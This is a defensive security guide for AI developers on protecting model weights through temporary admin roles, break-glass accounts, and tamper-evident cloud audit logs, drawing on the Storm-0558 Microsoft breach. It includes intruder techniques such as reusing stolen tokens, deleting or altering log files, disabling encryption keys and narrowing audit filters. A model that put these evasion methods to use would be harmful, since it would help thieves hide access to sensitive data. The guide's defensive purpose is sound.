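Entra's Privileged Identity Management can make administrator rights temporary. A person who is eligible for the Global Administrator role has to activate it before using it, and the activation expires after a limited time. The customer can require a second person to approve each activation, so someone who steals the password can't use the role immediately, and the request may alert the approver.

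Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes how this protection can fail. Many customers require only the standard second factor to activate a role, not a fresh check. A thief who has stolen a token (the proof of an earlier sign-in) that already records a second factor may be able to activate the role without providing another. Even if activation requires approval, a thief with a stolen long-lived token can wait for the real administrator to activate the role and then use it too. Short activations limit how long the thief can use the role, and dedicated computers for administrators make tokens harder to steal.

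Letting the role expire also doesn't turn off Azure's access switch, so the switch needs its own alarm. In a later attack, another group, Storm-2949, copied data from Azure storage for several days, according to VPN Central's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts to steal Microsoft 365 and Azure*. When a theft is that slow, an alarm at the start can still leave time to save most of the data.

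### Designing a break-glass identity

A break-glass identity is an emergency administrator login for when normal sign-in fails. The company's single sign-on may be down, a phone outage may block second factors, or a new access rule may shut out every administrator. Approval rules can also cause a lockout. Microsoft describes a tenant where every top administrator needs approval to activate the role, but nobody has chosen any approvers. Requests then go by default to the active administrators, and since there are none, no request can be approved.

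The emergency identity has to avoid all these dependencies. The design below follows Microsoft's guidance for the most part, with some additions for a developer that also worries about its own staff:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Number | Two for each organization or tenant |
| Sign-in | Directly with the cloud provider, with no link to the company directory |
| Second factor | Hardware keys, of a kind that administrators don't use every day |
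| Storage | A fireproof safe in each of two buildings |
| Holders | Security staff open the safes, and infrastructure staff know the password or PIN |
| Rights | Permanent, and exempt from rules that could block sign-in |
| Alarm | Calls and text messages at every attempt to sign in |
| Test | At least every 90 days, and after staff changes |

Having two emergency identities protects against a damaged key or a mistake in one login's settings. An AWS account has only one root user, so the second identity can be an ordinary user with administrator rights in the management account. Google Cloud's single sign-on doesn't apply to super administrators, so two of them can serve as the emergency identities without needing an exemption.

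Azure's mandatory second factor also applies to emergency accounts, so a long password in a sealed envelope is no longer enough to sign in. Customers that still rely on one may discover this during an outage.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for dual control of the credentials, and AWS likewise suggests that one group hold the root password and another the second factor. The developer also has to split control of account recovery. If one person controls both the email inbox and the phone number registered for the root user, that person can reset the login without having the password or the second factor. The developer shouldn't keep the root password in a password manager that runs in the account that the password unlocks.

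Exemptions make this identity dangerous because an intruder who obtained both halves would not face, for example, the device rule that delayed Storm-0501. Only the keys, the safes and the alarm protect it, so the developer should limit its exemptions to rules that could block an emergency sign-in, and review the exemptions whenever the rules change.

The alarm has to reach people when single sign-on is down, which rules out a chat system that uses the company login. It should go to several people, including at least one who holds neither half of the credentials. Failed attempts and any change to the identity, such as a newly registered key, should also trigger it. Because a top administrator can turn off alerts, the first message has to go out immediately, and the record behind it should be stored where this identity can't alter it. Afterwards, reviewers establish whether the use was a drill,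 a real emergency or misuse.

During a test, the holders should sign in from outside the office network and complete a harmless administrative task, because a written procedure isn't enough. In the Google developer forum thread *Workspace Super Admin cannot complete Google Cloud organization bootstrap*, a customer reported that the only super administrator unexpectedly couldn't regain control of an organization that had no Organization Administrator. Microsoft advises warning the monitoring staff before each drill, which avoids a false emergency. But a drill they expect doesn't show whether they would respond to a real alarm, so an occasional drill that only one manager knows about is worthwhile.

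### A stalled training run or a theft

Requiring two people delays an emergency sign-in, which can be expensive if a training run has stopped. A failure of single sign-on usually won't stop the run, because the machines use roles instead of staff logins. The delay becomes expensive if something else breaks during the outage, such as a file system, and nobody can sign in to repair it.

Suppose the run uses 10,000 accelerators at an illustrative $2 an hour each, so an idle hour costs $20,000. If the developer has two such emergencies a year and finding a second person adds three hours to each:

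2 × 3 × $20,000 = $120,000 a year

A thief with the emergency identity could steal the model. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and $120,000 is about 0.15 percent of that. On these figures, the two-person rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 0.15 percentage points. Larger runs cost more per idle hour, but their weights are also worth more, so the threshold may not change much. The calculation leaves out harm from misuse of a stolen model, and including it would strengthen the case for the rule.

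The developer can shorten the wait by appointing more holders. If each person has a 70 percent chance of answering at night, the chance of reaching at least one in both groups is:

(1 − 0.3ⁿ)², where n is the number of people in each group

Two people in each group give 83 percent, three give 95 percent and four give 98 percent. Real absences tend to coincide, for example on public holidays, so a rota is more reliable than a long list. Each additional holder is also another person a thief could bribe or deceive, though the thief would still need someone from each group.

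Most emergencies in a training run don't require the top identity. The developer can create a more limited emergency login in the training account, with permission to restart machines and repair the file system but no access to the accounts that hold the weights or keys. One on-call engineer could use it alone, and using it would set off the same alarm. The login still carries some risk because the engineer could reach the live weights on the training machines, but it can't be used to open the archive, delete the backups or change who governs the other accounts.

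## The 2023 Microsoft email breach and audit logs that intruders cannot alter

In May and June 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The customers' passwords and second factors offered no protection. The intruders belonged to Storm-0558, a group affiliated with China, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Customers could detect the intruders only with detailed logs, which few had.

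### How the State Department noticed

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret key so that its other services can recognise the token as genuine. The hacking group Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to sign its own tokens. Because of a flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted these tokens for email accounts at companies and government agencies. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

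The department first noticed unusual access to its mail on June 15. The next day, "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its analysts had written, raised several alerts. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log in which Microsoft records access to messages, for applications that didn't normally open the department's mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and these alerts could also have come from ordinary activity, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

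Microsoft included this log only in its more expensive licences. When it turned the log on for other victims after the breach, they could see only what happened from then on. The Commerce Department had to rely on Microsoft, which first dated the theft of the department's data to June 21 and later found access from June 6. British investigators didn't have the log either. They spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, because Microsoft's early advice had led them to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from them.

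Few organizations analysed the log in detail, so paying for it was not enough. The State Department had been tracking unusual mailbox access for three years. A developer can more easily write a rule to detect unusual reads of its weights bucket, because only a handful of roles should ever read it. The rule can raise an alert whenever a role connects from a new network to read a checkpoint, or reads an unreleased one.

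The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced the group's method of copying email and concluded that the group couldn't have used it without leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. Records of access to model weights should also come from the storage service, because an intruder who controls a training machine can alter its logs.

### The missing evidence of the key theft

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how Storm-0558 got the key, including a dishonest employee and a secret quantum computer. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (Microsoft, 2023) describes the route the company considered most probable. In this scenario, a system crash in April 2021 left the key in a crash dump (a saved copy of a program's memory), staff moved the dump to a network connected to the internet, and Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had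 no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still believed that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised the company for waiting months to correct a statement that customers had relied on. Because Microsoft didn't know how the key had been taken, it couldn't be sure that it had closed the route or that the group hadn't taken other keys.

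The dates also matter for deciding how long to keep logs. The group had access to the engineer's account between April and August 2021, and the State Department discovered the email theft 22 to 26 months later. If Microsoft had deleted each log after two years, the evidence might have been gone by then. The board recommends that providers keep logs of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggests ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs. A developer could similarly keep records of access to weights for as long as the model is worth stealing and for two years afterwards.

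### Free logs and longer retention

In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, published in July 2023, Microsoft promised customers on its standard plan detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other log types at no extra cost. It also promised to double the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft began extending retention in October 2023, but the email-access log took longer. Microsoft told customers in a notice that it expected to finish releasing that log by mid-September 2024.

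The expanded logs also create more work for customers. Microsoft warned that they could increase the data flowing into a customer's security tools by up to ten times. CISA published a guide to using the logs, the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook*.

In May 2024, Microsoft committed to keeping all security logs for its own systems for at least two years. By September, it had applied this policy to its identity systems, with records covering the whole life of its current signing keys. It had also moved the keys into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically.

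That same month, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs. A bug in its monitoring software interrupted log uploads between September 2 and 19, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs*. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra and the security monitoring service Sentinel among the affected products. Because the loss was partial, an alarm set to go off only when logs stopped completely might have missed it.

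The Cyber Safety Review Board also proposed a minimum standard for all cloud providers. Providers would log every access to customers' business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and not charge for them. AWS does not meet this standard because it charges for logs of file reads.

### Collecting logs from every account

The worked design for a weights account sends records to a separate log account. On AWS, a trail sets which events CloudTrail delivers to which bucket. The developer should create an organization trail, which covers every account in the organization, including accounts that join later. Member account administrators can't change or delete this trail.

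AWS delivers one copy of management events, its term for control-plane requests, for free. If a team also creates its own trail, AWS charges for the additional copy. Giving teams read access to their part of the central log is cheaper.

CloudTrail covers requests to AWS but not everything that happens in a training environment. The log account also needs:

- flow logs from the virtual networks
- the Kubernetes audit log, which records requests to the cluster
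- sign-ins to the company directory
- approvals for the restore and release roles

Each job also needs its own session name, because central logs can't tell apart jobs that share one credential, as OpenAI's did.

The developer needs two alarms for when events stop arriving. AWS produces a summary called a digest every hour, even when there was no activity, so a missing digest can trigger the first alarm. For the second, a small program can read a harmless test file in the weights bucket every ten minutes. The log account should then receive 144 records of these reads a day, and the alarm goes off after 30 minutes without one. The daily count can also reveal a partial loss like Microsoft's. If only 120 of these records arrive, about a sixth of all log records may be missing.

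### How signed digests reveal changes

A digest lists the log files that AWS delivered during the hour, with a hash of each. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it also contains the signature of the digest before it. The digests therefore form a chain:

```
12:00 digest: hashes of log files delivered 11:00-12:00, signature of 11:00 digest
13:00 digest: hashes of log files delivered 12:00-13:00, signature of 12:00 digest
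14:00 digest: hashes of log files delivered 13:00-14:00, signature of 13:00 digest
```

AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the text that AWS signs for each digest:

signatureₙ = Sign(private key, end time + location + hash(digestₙ) + signatureₙ₋₁)

AWS keeps the private key needed to create the signature and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The scheme therefore depends on AWS protecting its signing key better than Microsoft protected its 2016 key.

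Suppose a thief reads a checkpoint at 12:40 and the record goes into a log file that the 13:00 digest lists. The thief then gets into the log bucket and tries to hide the record. The developer can check the files with a command that starts at the newest digest and works backwards:

| What the thief does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Removes the record from the log file | The file's hash doesn't match the one in the digest |
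| Deletes the log file | The digest lists a file that isn't there |
| Alters the file and puts its new hash in the digest | The digest's signature is invalid |
| Deletes the 13:00 digest | The 14:00 digest refers to a missing digest |
| Deletes every digest from 13:00 onwards | The chain ends too early |
| Adds a false log file | Nothing, because no digest lists the file |

In the third and fourth cases, the developer can't verify any log file from that hour but can still verify those from earlier hours. To detect the fifth case, the developer has to know that newer digests should exist, which is another use for the hourly alarm. A false log file can mislead investigators only if they trust it, so they should use only files that a digest lists.

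Stopping and restarting CloudTrail begins a new chain with no link to the old one. A legitimate change to the trail can also begin a new chain, so the developer should record the reason for each one.

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, digests are on by default for new trails that customers create in the web console. A customer who uses the command-line tool has to turn them on. The check doesn't run automatically, so the developer should schedule it, perhaps daily, from an account that the training environment's administrators can't access.

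### What a retention lock adds

A digest can prove that a log file is missing but can't bring it back. S3's Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a stored version of a file for a set period. The developer can apply it to everything that arrives in the log bucket, including the digests. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
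|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a file early | Anyone with a special permission | Nobody, including the root user |
| Who can shorten the period | Anyone with that permission | Nobody |
| Remaining way to destroy the file | Use the permission | Delete the whole AWS account |

Governance mode is weaker than it may look, because S3's web console includes by default the explicit instruction that a request needs to override the lock. An administrator with the special permission can therefore delete a protected file there without adding that instruction.

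Compliance mode suits audit logs better, because the developer wants them to survive an intruder with full control of the log account. However, mistakes also last, so if someone sets the retention period to 20 years instead of two, the developer has to keep paying for the storage. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first.

An ordinary delete request still appears to succeed under either mode, but S3 only adds a marker that hides the file and keeps the locked version. An intruder can also upload a new version under the same name. Investigators who find a file missing or altered should therefore look for older versions before concluding the evidence is gone.

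### The price of recording every read

AWS records management events by default and lets customers search the last 90 days of them for free. These events show the developer who changed the weights bucket's policy, but not who read a checkpoint. AWS classes reads of individual files as data events, which it doesn't record by default and always charges for.

The current price is $0.10 for every 100,000 data events delivered to S3, according to AWS. Suppose 4,000 machines each read 500 checkpoint files ten times a day:

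4,000 × 500 × 10 = 20,000,000 reads a day

20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $20 a day

Programs often fetch a large file in parts, each with a separate request. With eight parts per file, the charge rises to $160 a day, which is still small for a company with 4,000 machines.

Training data is different, because a run may read billions of small files:

10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $10,000

| | Reads a day | Charge a day | Charge a year |
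|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 20 million | $20 | $7,300 |
| Datasets | 10 billion | $10,000 | $3.65 million |

Storing the logs costs extra. At an illustrative 1.5 kilobytes per record, the checkpoint reads produce 30 gigabytes of logs a day. AWS's pricing examples assume that compression makes logs five to ten times smaller, so two years of these records would take up about 2 to 4 terabytes. The dataset reads would add 1.5 to 3 terabytes every day.

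The sensible choice is to log every read of weights and only a sample of the rest, although a developer of this size could afford to log everything. If each of the 4,000 machines has eight accelerators at $2 an hour each, the cluster costs about $1.5 million a day, and logging everything for $10,000 a day would add less than 1 percent. But that comes to $3.65 million a year, which would pay for several analysts, who would probably do more for security than a complete record of dataset reads.

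CloudTrail selects events using filters such as bucket, folder and type of request, not at random. To sample a dataset of 100 equal folders, the developer could log reads in one folder and regularly switch to another. Someone who copies the whole dataset will appear in the log, but someone who copies one folder has only a 1 percent chance of appearing. The developer should log all writes and deletions, because they are much rarer than reads and can reveal tampering with the training data.

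AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show trends such as how often callers access files and how many requests fail. The summaries cost $0.03 per 100,000 events on top of the charge for the full records, so they wouldn't reduce the bill for the dataset. For the checkpoint reads, they would add $6 a day.

### Google Cloud and Azure

All three clouds record changes to resources by default and leave out most reads of stored files:

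| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free record of changes | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
| Reads of stored files | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default |
| Central collection | Organization trail | Organization-level log sink | A setting on each resource, which Azure Policy can apply |
| Write-once storage | Object Lock | Locked buckets | Locked immutability policies |
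| Signed chain of digests | Yes | No | No |

Google protects the basic record most strongly, because customers can't turn off or shorten its log of administrative changes. But Google doesn't log reads of files that a customer has made public, even when the customer has turned on read logging. If someone made a bucket of model weights public by mistake, the ordinary audit log wouldn't show who had downloaded them.

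Azure does not log reads from a storage account until the customer turns on read logging for that account, either directly or through an Azure Policy. Azure's free log records only changes, so an intruder who only views a subscription's settings leaves no entry there, whereas AWS records such requests.

Google and Azure usually charge for logs by volume instead of by event, so the cost depends on the length of each record. A developer using either can build its own digest chain by regularly hashing its log files and storing the hashes with another provider, but its software must create the hashes before an intruder can reach the files.

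### Weak points that remain

An intruder can leave a log running but change which events it includes. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that the Russian group behind the Microsoft test tenant intrusion had turned off detailed auditing for particular users in a victim's tenant, then collected their email. On AWS, changing the filter does not break the digest chain, because the digests cover only the files that CloudTrail delivers. The test reads would reveal a filter that excluded the weights bucket, but not one that excluded only the intruder's role. Any change to the trail therefore needs to trigger an alarm, in addition to the service control policy that reserves such changes for one role.

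Someone could also make the logs unreadable by deleting their encryption key, a tactic Storm-0501 used on a victim's files. A compliance lock stops the log files from being deleted, but it doesn't protect the key. Disabling the key also stops new logs from being delivered. The developer should keep the key in the log account or let S3 encrypt the logs with its own key, which customers can't delete.

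Logs also arrive late. CloudTrail usually delivers events about five minutes after a request, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, and the digest can take another hour. If processing delays leave log files out of a digest, AWS lists them later in a separate "backfill" digest. Without a bandwidth limit, a thief could finish copying the weights before these logs trigger an alarm.

Some interfaces leave no record. CloudTrail doesn't log reads on the fast file system that holds the newest checkpoints, so the developer needs records from the training machines, which an intruder on those machines could alter. Providers also fail to log some of their own interfaces. In 2023 Datadog described an undocumented AWS interface, already fixed by then, that had let callers read identity settings without leaving an entry in CloudTrail. The old directory interface involved in the 2025 Entra ID flaw had a similar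 logging gap.

The last weak point is an administrator who controls both the workloads and the logs. If Code Spaces had kept logs under the control panel that the intruder took over, they would have been as exposed as its backups. A separate log account protects the logs from administrators of the training account, but not from administrators of the management account, who can stop the organization trail or close the log account. AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days, so the developer has some time to recover them.

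A second copy of the weights-access records, kept outside the organization, is worth the small cost. AWS's checking command doesn't work on files moved from their original location, so the developer needs its own tool to verify the copy. The developer also needs to save AWS's public keys and the newest digest's signature, which AWS stores alongside the digest rather than inside it.
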